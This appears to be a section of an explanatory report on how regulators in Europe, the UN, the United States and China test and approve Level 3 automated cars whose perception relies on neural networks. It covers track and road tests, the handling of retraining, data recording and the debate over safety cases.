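Annex 5 lists the minimum track tests. The car has to avoid hitting a stationary car, motorcycle or pedestrian, an object that partly or fully blocks its lane, and a row of obstacles. It must also cope when the vehicle ahead swerves and reveals an obstacle. To test the forward detection range, the technical service places a motorcycle and a pedestrian dummy in the car's own lane and at the outer edges of the neighbouring lanes.

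The authority chooses the speeds, the targets and their positions. Some tests must be difficult enough to create an imminent risk of collision. The annex also allows unusual targets, such as very small vehicles or ones with plastic bodywork that radar detects poorly.

An authority could use a pallet as the object that blocks the lane, but it doesn't have to. The annex defines a "passable object" as one the car can drive over without unreasonable risk. At 130 km/h a pallet hardly fits that description, but a manufacturer and an assessor could disagree about flatter objects.

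The annex's general rules don't set a number of repetitions. Ten faultless runs towards a stationary car would show, with 95% confidence, only that the car misses fewer than 26% of such targets under those conditions. In the invented example from the discussion of testing, the required rate was about one late detection in 33,000. Track tests can confirm that the car has the abilities its maker describes, but not that they work reliably enough.

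### On the road

After the track tests, the authority assesses the car in ordinary traffic under Annex 6. The test includes at least five hours in heavy congestion and, if the system can drive in free-flowing traffic, at least ten hours in those conditions. The authority can stop after 16 hours even if it has not reached these minimums, provided the car has encountered every mandatory situation.

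In BMW's published example, a vehicle standing partly in the lane is a once-in-50-hours hazard, so a 16-hour test has only a 27% chance of including at least one.

The mandatory situations include vehicles merging ahead, lorries as lead vehicles and repeated changes of speed limit. Roadworks, closed lanes and approaching emergency vehicles are only "recommended". If none occurs within 16 hours, the manufacturer can submit results from its own tests instead. Making roadworks optional is hard to defend after Waymo's experience in freeway construction zones. Roadworks are easy to find, and an authority could plan a route that includes them.

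Assessors measure following distances and the car's position in its lane. They may judge other behaviour qualitatively, such as whether the car brakes for no reason.

### What is public about the German approvals

If the system passes, the authority grants approval and notifies the other countries that apply the regulation. Cars approved in Germany carry the mark E1. Recognition abroad doesn't establish that the car obeys local traffic rules, so the approval form lists the countries whose rules the manufacturer says an assessment has covered. Under the amendment due for a vote in March 2027, the authority would have to consult those countries at least 30 days before granting approval, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

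The KBA originally approved Drive Pilot in 2021, and other countries that apply the regulation must accept that approval until 1 September 2027. The 95 km/h version had to be approved under the revised regulation, which requires a detection range of at least 82.5 metres at that speed.

The public record on Mercedes and BMW consists mostly of dates, top speeds and operating conditions. Neither the KBA nor the companies appear to have published an assessment report, the number of track runs, the hazards the assessors checked or the error rates they accepted. BMW's engineers have described their method, but with unrealistic numbers. Outsiders know that the evidence satisfied the KBA but can't tell how strong it was.

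### What does the assessor see of a neural network?

The manufacturer must list every input to the system, with each input's working range and its effect on the car's behaviour. This is straightforward for a speed sensor but impossible for every pixel of a camera image, so the manufacturer presumably lists something like "front camera" as a single input.

The manufacturer also has to outline the software architecture, name its design methods and tools, and show how it arrived at the system's logic. For a trained network, this last requirement should cover the training data and process. An assessor can ask how many images show lost loads, or how often the network misses stationary cars at night. But the regulation doesn't require any particular answer, so a manufacturer with only 50 images of lost loads complies if the assessor accepts its argument.

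Only one sentence in the regulation appears to be aimed at machine learning. It requires the manufacturer to document the data processing for "continuous learning algorithms", meaning software that keeps learning in use. Carmakers usually freeze a network's weights before installing it, and the requirement doesn't apply to frozen networks.

GlobalAutoRegs' *AI* (2025) records that in March 2025 Britain and Germany told WP.29, the UN vehicle forum, that approval authorities and technical services had no frame of reference for auditing how manufacturers develop AI for safety-critical functions. By then, Germany's authority had already approved Level 3 systems from Mercedes and BMW. The statement suggests that the assessors had to work out for themselves what counted as good evidence for a neural network, though it was about AI in vehicles generally and doesn't prove that their assessments were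 poor.

WP.29 set up a working group to write guidance. GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial intelligence in vehicles* (2025) lists a proposal from September 2025 for assessing the datasets behind automated driving. The group's formal document is due in June 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### The UN regulations of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, WP.29 adopted two closely related sets of rules for automated driving systems of all kinds. It adopted two because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's type approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States and China.

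As of December 2026, authorities can't yet approve a car under Regulation 185. The United Nations (2026) notified its members of the text on 30 July, and they have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will enter into force around 30 January 2027. UN News had expected the rules to enter into force in about a month, which was too early for Regulation 185.

The vote in June established the global regulation, but the regulation doesn't change any country's law. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each member is expected to start its own procedure for adopting all or part of it, and a member that decides it can't do so has to explain why.

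Both texts depend on a safety case rather than one fixed measure of performance, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains. An independent reviewer examines the safety case, and an authority assesses it and audits the company's safety management system. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 that the rules rely more on these elements and in-service monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

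Simulation has a larger role under the new rules. Under Regulation 157, manufacturers can use it for situations that are hard to stage, but it can't replace the required track and road tests. Under the new rules, manufacturers are expected to combine simulation, track tests and road tests, and to prove that their simulation tools are credible. The draft also covered the qualifications of individuals who work with those tools.

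An authority may then run confirmatory tests of its own. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lets the authority use simulation for these tests as well, and test the car outside its operational design domain. Testing outside the domain would be a good way to check whether the car notices a row of cones that it isn't designed to handle. The guidance also requires an explanation of any collision during the manufacturer's road tests. If the driving system helped to cause the collision, the manufacturer must show what it has changed before the authority can approve the car.

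After a car goes on sale, the manufacturer must notify the authority quickly of critical events and report regularly on wider trends. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the European Commission suggested in October 2026 adding an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. The groups of Waymo incidents show why such a plan could be useful.

*UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026) points out that the rules are technology-neutral. A safety claim therefore needs support whether it concerns a trained network or handwritten code. This neutrality avoids tying the law to today's networks, but it gives assessors no guidance on what support is enough. In March 2026, with the drafts nearly finished, Sweden's representative told WP.29 that authorities would eventually need clearer guidance on assessing AI.

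Regulation 157 remains available, so a carmaker with a motorway system for up to 130 km/h should be able to choose between its detailed thresholds and the broader Regulation 185. A Level 3 system for ordinary roads would need Regulation 185. The UN is still changing both regulations. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it plans at least two rounds of amendments to the new rules, with final drafts due by January 2029.

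### The United States and China

| Rules | Who decides before customers can use the system | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | National approval authority | In force |
| UN Regulation 185 | National approval authority | Due in force around 30 January 2027 |
| United States | The manufacturer, plus states that require a permit | No federal approval before sale |
| China | Industry ministry | Permits for named models, operators and roads |

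An American manufacturer certifies that its car meets the federal safety standards, but none of those standards measures how well an automated system drives. The law requires them to be objective. NHTSA has said that "the data, methods, and metrics" for such a standard on automated driving don't yet exist, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, suppliers and technology companies. NHTSA can investigate defects, but mainly after the cars are on the road.

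In January 2025, NHTSA proposed AV STEP, a voluntary programme for evaluating automated vehicles and overseeing them more closely. It has since withdrawn the proposal (Crowell & Moring, *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). That leaves permits from states such as California, which differ in their requirements, as the main official check before customers can use a Level 3 car.

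China's product permits are narrower than a European type approval. China is also preparing national rules for automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that China's representative told a UN working party in January 2026 that these rules build on the draft global regulation and add more detailed provisions. A manufacturer approved in Germany would still need separate permission in China, which has not joined the 1958 agreement.

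### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 comes closest to a legal standard for training data. For high-risk AI systems, it requires datasets that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. It also sets requirements for accuracy, robustness and human oversight.

These requirements don't apply directly to a car's perception network, because the Act leaves vehicles to the EU's type-approval laws. It amends those laws so that the European Commission has to take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes vehicle rules on AI safety components. Until it writes such rules for Level 3 cars, a carmaker can get approval under Regulation 157 without showing that its training data are representative.

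Tesla has pursued EU approval for its supervised driving system through the Dutch authority, RDW. EU law lets one country provisionally approve a technology that existing rules don't cover, and the member states then vote on whether the approval should apply throughout the Union. That vote is pending. Because the system is Level 2, even a vote in Tesla's favour would not establish that its perception is reliable enough for a driver who isn't watching the road.

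### What happens when the network is retrained?

Regulation 157 defines software as "digital data and instructions", which covers a network's weights. A manufacturer that retrains the network has therefore changed the software, even if the code stays the same.

The approved software has an identification number, the R157SWIN. The manufacturer must notify the authority of every modification to the approved vehicle type. The authority can revise the documents if the change is unlikely to do appreciable harm. It extends the approval if the change calls for more tests or alters an entry on the approval form, and it can require a new approval for a larger change.

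Raising Drive Pilot's top speed from 60 to 95 km/h clearly changed the form, which lists the top speed. Whether retraining changes it is less obvious. The form also lists the identification number, but under UN Regulation 156, which covers software updates, that number has to change only if the update leads to an extension or a new approval. Someone, usually the manufacturer, first has to judge whether the new weights matter.

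That judgement is difficult because a retrained network can agree with the old one almost everywhere and still miss many more hazards. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), Canada has asked the UN's AI working group to add this kind of regression to its list of risks, along with "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network loses an earlier ability. Regulation 157 doesn't specify how many old tests a new network must repeat or how many new errors are acceptable. A sensible minimum would be to require manufacturers to run both versions on the same protected set of recordings and explain every dangerous difference.

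Britain and Germany have proposed a smaller step. When an authority extends an approval, the manufacturer would have to meet clearer rules on keeping its safety management system up to date. This proposal is also due for a vote in March 2027.

### What the car records and the maker reports

Each approved car has a data storage system that records when the automation starts and stops, every transition demand and its cause, emergency manoeuvres, severe failures and detected collisions. Each entry has a timestamp accurate to within a second and can be matched to the software version. Investigators with access to enough cars could find out whether emergency manoeuvres became more common after an update.

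The required entries don't include camera images or a list of the objects the car detected. They can show whether the system or the driver was in control when the car hit a pallet, but not whether the network missed the pallet or misclassified it as a shadow. The log also overwrites its oldest entries when it is full. A footnote in the regulation equates 2,500 entries with about six months of use.

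Manufacturers have to monitor safety-relevant incidents and report critical ones, such as collisions with other road users, to the approval authority. Regulation 157 doesn't require them to report the distance driven at Level 3, so the authority can't calculate an incident rate from the reports.

Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, wants NHTSA to collect data on that distance. It also wants crash reports to include whether the car had left its operational design domain and whether it had asked the driver to take over. The last item would be especially useful for a Level 3 car, because a crash with no transition demand suggests that the software may not have recognised the danger.

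### Can anyone check a safety case?

Manufacturers can adapt a safety case to new technology. One carmaker may rely on lidar to catch what its camera network misses, while another may use several cameras and make a different argument for its system's safety. A fixed test might suit only one of these designs, and a manufacturer could train its network to pass the test without making it better at detecting objects that aren't in the test.

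The drawback is that the result depends on the assessor. Two authorities could read the same argument and disagree, and the rules set no numerical threshold that would settle the disagreement. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complains that manufacturers have to cover "reasonably foreseeable" situations without knowing how many scenarios are enough.

The Alliance supports safety cases in principle but opposes official review before sale in the United States. It argues that no country has the technical capacity to assess them in the depth expected under the UN rules, and that waiting for approval would delay safer cars. Consumer Reports takes nearly the opposite view, warning that safety cases could turn into "unreviewed self-attestations" without independent assessment.

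The Alliance has an obvious interest in lighter regulation, but its point about capacity is serious, and the British and German statement on AI partly supports it. That point is a better argument for hiring and training assessors than for doing without them. If specialists at an authority can't tell whether the evidence is good enough, the public has little reason to rely on the manufacturer's judgement alone. Crash figures are a poor substitute for expert assessment, because they can take years to reveal a dangerous weakness.

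Secrecy is harder to resolve. A detailed safety case can reveal years of engineering work to competitors, and American manufacturers also fear that opponents in court will use it against them. Yet the Alliance suggests publishing redacted versions where appropriate. A table could show how often the system missed stationary cars, pedestrians and lost loads, next to the limits the authority accepted. Outside researchers could then check whether the limits make sense, and the table would reveal little about the design.

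In a Consumer Reports survey of 2,130 American adults in December 2024, 59% strongly supported a simpler check, a "vision test" of whether automated vehicles detect and respond to other road users and objects as well as a human driver would. Another 20% somewhat supported it. About 3,000 varied encounters without a miss would show with 95% confidence that a system overlooks fewer than one object in 1,000. A motorway car needs to be far more reliable than that, but ten runs on a track can show much less. If the authority chose new objects for each application and kept them secret until the test, manufacturers couldn't train for them.
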